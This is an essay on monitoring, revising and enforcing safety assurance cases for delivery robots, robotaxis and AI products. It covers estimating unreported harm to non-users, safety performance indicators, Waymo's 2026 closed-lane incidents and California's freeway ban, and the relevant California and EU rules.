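The test also depends on how readily each group reports harm. If a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and its members are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average person to report harm, their true risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75 ÷ 1.25). For non-users, underreporting matters more than overreporting. A group with twice the average risk whose members are half as likely to report harm will file only its expected share of reports, and collecting more reports will not correct this.

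Applying the method to a pavement raises two more problems. First, the organiser has to know what share of pedestrians use wheelchairs, and there is no equivalent of vaccination records for people passing a robot, so somebody would have to count them on the street. Second, the test compares groups, so it will not detect a robot that endangers everyone equally. To detect that, the organiser needs the number of injuries per hour of robot operation.

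### Estimating the cases nobody reported

A reporting scheme collects only some cases, but comparing two schemes can help to roughly estimate how many are missing. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. A biologist marks some fish, releases them, catches a second batch and counts how many have marks.

Suppose that, in one year, hospitals record 120 people injured by delivery robots and the council's helpline records 80. By matching names, researchers find that 24 people are on both lists. The hospitals therefore recorded 24 of the 80 people on the helpline's list, or 30%. If they recorded 30% of everyone injured, the total is:

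120 ÷ 0.30 = 120 × 80 ÷ 24 = 400

The two lists contain 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different people, so an estimated 224 are on neither list. A company that relied only on the council's helpline would have reported a fifth of the estimated total.

With an overlap of only 24 people, chance alone gives a 95% interval for the total of roughly 280 to 500. Matching errors can also distort the estimate. If six of the 24 people gave the helpline a nickname and the researchers failed to match them, the overlap would fall to 18 and the estimate would rise to 533.

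The more serious problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, so that being on one does not affect a person's chance of being on the other. Suppose there really were 400 injuries, but hospital staff gave patients the helpline's number, so more people appeared on both lists. If the overlap rose to 40, the estimate would fall to 240. If instead people who had been to hospital saw no point in ringing the helpline, the overlap might fall to 12, and the estimate would rise to 800.

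For harm to non-users, the first kind of error is probably more common. Someone who speaks the local language, trusts officials and has time to complain is more likely to appear on both lists, while an undocumented migrant may avoid both. If another 200 people had no chance of appearing on either list, the estimate would stay at 400 when the true total was 600. An assurance case should usually treat the result as a minimum, unless there is good reason to think people on one list are less likely to appear on the other. A third list from a different kind of source, such as a charity that works with migrants, would help to test this.

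### Asking non-users directly

Surveys can reach people who would never report a harm. For its Public Record, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64% feared that AI would cause job losses. Surveying the public and not just customers is a real improvement, but fear of job losses does not show that anyone has lost a job, and a high figure could reflect news coverage as easily as experience. An assurance case needs questions about events, such as "In the past month, did you turn back or step into the road because a robot was in your way?"

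Such questions work best for common harms. If robots injure 1 in 1,000 residents a year, a survey of 2,000 people would find two cases on average, with a 14% chance of finding none. A survey of 52,000 would find about 52. But if 0.5% of the people who were not injured misread the question or remembered an incident from an earlier year, they would add about 260 false cases. The survey's estimate would then be six times the true rate. Asking when and where each injury happened would remove some of these mistakes.

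Sentinel sites are better for rare and serious harms. In public health, these are a small number of clinics that look for every case of a disease, so officials don't have to rely on scattered reports. A council could choose two hospitals and have staff ask every injured pedestrian whether a robot was involved, recording the answer even when it is no. A month without cases would then be some evidence that robot injuries are rare, whereas a month without calls to a helpline might only mean that people haven't heard of it. If the two hospitals treat a quarter of the town's injured pedestrians and record 15 robot injuries in a year, the town probably had about 60.

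This calculation works only if the sites resemble the rest of the town in how many robots pass and who lives nearby. A company that knew which hospitals were taking part could also send its robots elsewhere. And hospitals see only people hurt badly enough to come in. The council could find out whether the man with the walking frame has stopped going to the shops by asking a day centre or a visiting nurse service to put the same few questions to its clients every three months.

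### Manipulation and surveillance

Anyone can submit false reports to an open reporting scheme. In the betting example, five invented reports from supposed wheelchair users would trigger an alarm if they arrived first, since 1.9 to the fifth power is almost 25. A rival robot company might have a motive to submit them. Ten false reports from other pedestrians would instead cut the stake by about two-thirds and delay a genuine alarm.

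The organiser can limit false reports by visiting the site, asking the robot company for its route records and accepting one report per telephone number. Requiring proof of identity would deter honest reports from people who are afraid of the authorities. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation and to minor precautions, such as moving the robots away from a corner, but not automatically to the loss of a permit. The company can then clear its name within days, so I don't think the risk of false reports justifies having no scheme.

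Surveillance is the harder objection, because monitoring can cause the kind of harm it is meant to find. The robots already carry cameras. With face recognition, the company could work out whether the man with the walking frame still comes to the town centre, and how often everyone else does. None of these people agreed to that. Usage logs raise the same problem. The landlord's conversation with the chatbot may include his tenant's name, address and debts, but only he accepted the privacy policy.

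Most of the questions in this example can be answered less intrusively. A person with a clicker can count pedestrians, a robot can record that something blocked its path without storing the picture, and an interviewer can ask the man why he stays at home. These methods cost more per fact than software and will miss some people. Matching hospital and helpline records requires names, but a hospital or university can do the matching and give the company only the three totals.

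A developer can justify searching conversations much more closely for a grave harm, such as the sexual abuse of children, than for blocked pavements. Either way, whoever writes the assurance case should state which decision the data could change. If the council would allow 100 robots whatever the results, it has no good reason to record who walks past them.

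## Revising, reviewing and enforcing the case

Monitoring changes little unless someone has agreed in advance how to respond to the results. An assurance case can record that agreement by attaching an indicator to a claim. The entry for each indicator needs a measure, a threshold, a response, a deadline and a person responsible, as in these invented examples.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold | Response | Deadline | Person responsible |
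|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis enter closed freeway lanes at most once a month on average | Entries found in vehicle logs and police reports | 2 in 30 days | Stop driverless freeway trips | 24 hours | Head of fleet operations |
| Delivery robots keep dropped kerbs clear | Blockages confirmed by a site visit | 3 at one corner in a month | Ban waiting at that corner | 1 week | Robot company's town manager |
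| The robots do not keep older people at home | Share of day-centre clients who have stopped walking to the shops | 5 percentage points above last year | Halve the fleet and interview those clients | 1 month | Council transport officer |

### Indicators that can defeat a claim

UL 4600 calls these quantities safety performance indicators. Each one is tied to a particular claim, unlike other figures a robotaxi company tracks, such as the average wait for a ride. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is in serious doubt, and the company has to fix the argument as well as the vehicle.

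Indicators attached to the narrower claims can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Suppose a case relies on robots detecting 99.9% of pedestrians, and the rate on real pavements drops to 99%. The detection claim has failed, but an indicator that counted only injuries would not show it. The author can also monitor an assumption, for example that the road authority tells the company about every lane closure. To catch hazards missing from the case, the company can count reports of any kind of harm the case does not mention and set the threshold at one, so that the first report of a startled guide dog would oblige the author to add a claim.

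A higher threshold raises fewer false alarms but misses more problems. If the true rate at which robotaxis enter closed lanes is one a month, chance alone will produce two or more entries in about 26% of months, and four or more in about 2%. But if the true rate rose to three a month, a threshold of four would miss the change in the first month about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for a threshold of two. A low threshold therefore suits a minor response, such as a short pause, and a higher one suits the loss of a permit.

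In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic" safety cases, which are revised as operating data arrive. The people maintaining a case identify doubts in its argument, monitor data that bear on those doubts, analyse what the data mean for the claims, and respond. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, adapts the idea to general-purpose models, using the cyberattack template as an example. In this version, software stores the links between indicators and claims. If a new model scores higher on the hacking exercises, the software can mark every claim that relied on the old score.

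That would save a lot of work in a case with hundreds of claims, but the software cannot find a link that the author never recorded. Frequent revision also makes it easy to weaken a case without anyone noticing. If the robots exceed their limit of one injury per million hours and the author raises the limit to two, the case is up to date again but pedestrians are no safer. Someone outside the company should approve any change to a threshold, especially one made after the company has seen the data.

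### Waymo's closed lanes

In May 2026, Waymo paused freeway rides because its vehicles were driving into closed construction zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions. The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Daniel Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

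The incursions continued. Waymo's November recall papers list 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that three vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). These may be the same three entries that the recall papers date to 9 November. On 6 November, another Waymo tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

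On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It restricted both the company's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order became public on 17 November. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets.

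Waymo had filed two new recalls by 21 November, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026). They appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed lanes, and the other vehicles that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had solved one problem before it filed the recall and was still working on the other. For closed lanes, the remedy for now is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

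Waymo has not published its detailed argument for freeway driving, so outsiders don't know how it worded its claims. But any case for driverless freeway trips needs a claim that the vehicles stay out of closed lanes, or enter them so rarely that the risk to road workers is acceptable. After the June recall, a case would also have needed a claim that the correction worked. The autumn incidents defeated that claim. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV found the incursions had recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions.

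If Waymo had used the invented indicator in the table, it would have stopped freeway trips once two incidents had occurred within 30 days. That would have been by 6 November, five days before the DMV acted, and possibly in early October.

### Why a low injury rate did not settle it

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents". Its record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers covers only surface streets, so it is very weak evidence about freeway construction zones.

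The lack of injuries in the autumn incidents is not very reassuring either. If each incident had a 24% chance of injuring someone, there would be a 5% chance of 11 in a row without an injury, so 11 harmless incidents cannot rule out a risk that high. The true risk is probably much lower. But 11 incidents in 40 days is about 100 a year, and if only one in 50 injured a worker, about two workers would be hurt every year. These workers are a small group, so their injuries would hardly affect an average for all road users.

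The DMV's test also does not require an injury. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an imminent hazard as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur, or get worse, before an investigation can finish. If a regulator waited for crash statistics, road workers would be exposed to the hazard while the data accumulated.

The best argument against the ban is that human drivers also crash into roadworks, so workers may be no safer if passengers switch to human-driven cars. To support that argument, Waymo would need to show how often its vehicles and human drivers enter closed lanes per freeway mile. Waymo can collect those figures much more easily than the workers can, so it seems reasonable to restrict the service until it has them.

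Keeping the vehicles off freeways also shifts risk from road workers to pedestrians and cyclists. A trip across Los Angeles that used to follow the freeway now passes many more crossings, so pedestrians and cyclists encounter more robotaxis. Under UL 4600's rule on exclusions, a revised case would have to argue that this added risk is acceptable.

The DMV wants proof that the vehicles can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lets them back on freeways, and Potter reports that the department has given no date for this. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the department to lift a restriction once it is satisfied that the company has addressed the deficiencies. Since one correction has already failed, the DMV should ask for evidence that this one keeps working, such as several months of supervised driving past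 real closures.

### Harm that is slow or hard to reverse

A closed-lane indicator works because the company can see each incident within hours and can stop the next one. Many effects on society take much longer to appear:

people harmed before the response works = people harmed per year × (years until the effect appears + years until someone measures it + years until the response works)

Suppose an AI office assistant prevents 2,000 trainees a year from getting their first job in a profession. If the effect on careers becomes visible after three years, the statistics come out six months later, and the developer takes another six months to respond, the product will have harmed 8,000 people. A stricter threshold would not help much, because most of the delay occurs before there is anything to measure. The developer could instead monitor advertised vacancies, which might fall within three months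 and appear in statistics three months after that. With the same six-month response, the product would harm 2,000 people. Vacancies are a less reliable measure of damaged careers, so this indicator would give more false alarms.

Some harms cannot be reversed after an indicator detects them. If robotaxis take so many passengers that a bus company closes a route and sells its buses, the route may not come back when the robotaxis leave. A developer cannot recall an AI model that people have downloaded. In these cases the company has to limit exposure before the harm occurs, usually by releasing the product in stages.

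Staged release limits how many people a false claim can hurt, but it provides less evidence than companies may suggest. Twenty delivery robots working ten hours a day run for a total of 73,000 hours a year. If they injure nobody in that year, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the rate is below one injury per 24,000 hours. To support a claim of one per million hours, the same 20 robots would need to run for 41 years without an injury. The first stage can therefore catch a badly flawed robot, but the company will still rely mainly on trials and simulation when it expands the release.

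California already requires companies to proceed in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They test with a safety driver, then without one, and then apply to deploy, and ordinary vehicles need at least 50,000 miles of testing at each phase. A fleet that matched the human benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, would average about 0.34 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and have a 71% chance of finishing the phase without one.

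Small stages also miss effects that begin only when there are many robots. The man with the walking frame who stays at home once there are more than 250 robots will not notice the first 20. The case for each stage therefore needs a separate argument about how more robots would affect people like him, and the stages near 250 should add fewer robots and last longer.

A council can help by issuing permits that expire. If the company has to show after two years that older residents still go out, missing evidence counts against it. With a permanent permit, the council has to prove harm before it can act. California's testing permits last two years, but its deployment permits stay valid until the DMV suspends or revokes them or the company gives them up.

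### Who can challenge a case

Someone other than the case's author has to be able to say that an indicator is badly chosen or a response too weak. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a process for independent evaluators. It consists of a table of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each group, a rubric that rates the system against good practice, and a report template adapted from accounting. The groups range from company leaders and developers to end users and affected communities. The evaluator examines how people built the system as well as its results, and recommends improvements.

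The researchers interviewed six experts and tried the process on two tools, one that tags business documents for a large company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They found early evidence that the process is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system. They concluded that evaluators need some flexibility and that the timing of an evaluation matters.

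These results are encouraging, but the test was small. The research team ran both trials itself, so the evidence that other people could use the process comes from the interviews. Kim and colleagues say that larger and longer studies are needed, and they do not try to show that a better process causes better outcomes. They define a third party as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, that definition includes a colleague from another department, although the paper's purpose is to avoid conflicts of interest. The rubric could supply evidence or defeaters for an assurance case, but a high score for good practice does not show that people who need housing are treated fairly.

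A regulator has powers that an invited evaluator lacks. The California DMV can demand video, software versions and a list of similar incidents from a robotaxi company, and it can consult outside experts when it reviews a safety case. It can respond with measures between a warning and a full shutdown, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a ban on one type of road. It can also immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall.

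Affected people have fewer formal rights than companies do. A company that receives an immediate restriction has five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The rules give no such right to a road worker who thinks the DMV should have acted sooner. But anyone can report an incident, and the DMV may open an inquiry after a credible report from the public or on a public platform. Since July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours.

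People can also raise objections through the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. CPUC (2026), its letter on Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, discusses responses from stakeholders, which at least puts objections on record. But a pedestrian who objects has to comment on a plan about passengers' safety rather than pedestrians'. A better arrangement would let a road workers' union or disability group submit defeaters to the assurance case itself and require a written answer to each one.

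Courts usually act after someone is hurt. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would not publish, including records of doubts that its engineers raised and its managers dismissed. But the claimant generally has to link an injury to the system, which is much easier for a worker hit by a robotaxi than for a translator whose rates have fallen. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage engineers from writing their doubts down. A regulator can reduce that problem by requiring companies to record defeaters and penalising them for omitting any they knew about.

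### Criticisms of the method

System safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may interpret doubtful results generously. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe. Supporters of safety cases reply that the search for defeaters does this. Their reply is convincing only if the people searching have time, access and no reason to want the case to succeed. A company could pay a separate team for each serious defeater it finds and let that team report directly to the regulator.

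Another criticism is that safety cases turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's review found that the people who prepared the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robotaxi company could make a similar mistake after driving 271 million miles, particularly if it treated its record on city streets as evidence that its cars were safe on freeways.

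Habli and colleagues accept that a safety case can degenerate into bureaucracy, but argue that its greatest strength is the mindset behind it, which encourages people to engage with safety openly and continually. That is probably true of organisations that use the method well, but an organisation with the wrong mindset can produce an equally long document. A reviewer can partly tell the two kinds of organisation apart by choosing a few claims at random, asking for the original logs, and checking whether a doubt has ever led to a change in the product. The reviewer should be suspicious of a company that has revised its case 30 times and never delayed a release.

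There is little robust evidence that safety cases reduce harm, and this is the hardest criticism of them to answer. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. Such evidence is hard to collect because serious accidents are rare, and because governments often introduced safety cases after a disaster, along with new inspectors and stricter rules, so the effects are hard to separate.

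Researchers could still test part of this question by planting known faults in the evidence for a fictional robotaxi, giving half the reviewers a structured argument and the other half the same evidence in ordinary reports, and counting how many faults each group finds. This would show whether the method helps reviewers, but not whether it saves lives. Until someone runs such tests, the main argument for the method is that a company that publishes only test results leaves everyone else to guess why those results should reassure a pedestrian.

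### What the law requires

California comes close to requiring an assurance case for autonomous vehicles. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, a company applying to deploy them must give the DMV a comprehensive description of its safety case. Under the rules' definition, the case must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury "or exacerbating injury". The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department removed the word "completed" from the definition because manufacturers must refine the case throughout the system's life. The department asks manufacturers to explain how the evidence supports the case, but not to submit all the evidence, and it does not prescribe a single standard.

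Companies must also report crashes, along with quarterly figures for miles driven, system failures and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes. The mileage figures should make it easier to calculate crash rates for Waymo's rivals. But none of these reports clearly covers a robotaxi that drives into a closed lane and out again without crashing. The DMV may hear about it only if a police officer or passer-by sees it.

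The rules leave other gaps for non-users. A company must update its description before it moves to a new type of road or area, adds a vehicle model, or raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. That list does not include a larger fleet or new driving software, although either could change the risk to pedestrians. The required argument concerns accidents and injuries, so it can leave out other harms to bus passengers and taxi drivers. The privacy rules protect the vehicle's owner, lessee and passengers, but not the people its cameras film on the pavement.

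The EU's AI Act covers many more products, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment that banned undressing tools also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers will then have to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some companies will also have to document which groups their use of a system may affect, which could include rejected job applicants.

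The file required of a provider covers several parts of an assurance case, but it need not include the argument that connects them. A provider of a hiring tool could list the risks, the tests and the monitoring plan in separate sections and never explain why the tests show that applicants are safe from the risks. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, providers also assess their own compliance. No provider's file covers the combined effect of many hiring tools on young workers.

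Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice must also justify in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if they have reason to think that something has seriously undermined it. This is very close to a claim with defeaters and indicators. However, the code is voluntary, and developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. The risks they must always examine are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a developer could sign the code without submitting any argument about translators' wages.

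American states have focused on catastrophes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The hypothetical chatbot that harms 6,000 people a day through separate small frauds would not meet that definition, so its developer could comply with the law without making any argument about those frauds.
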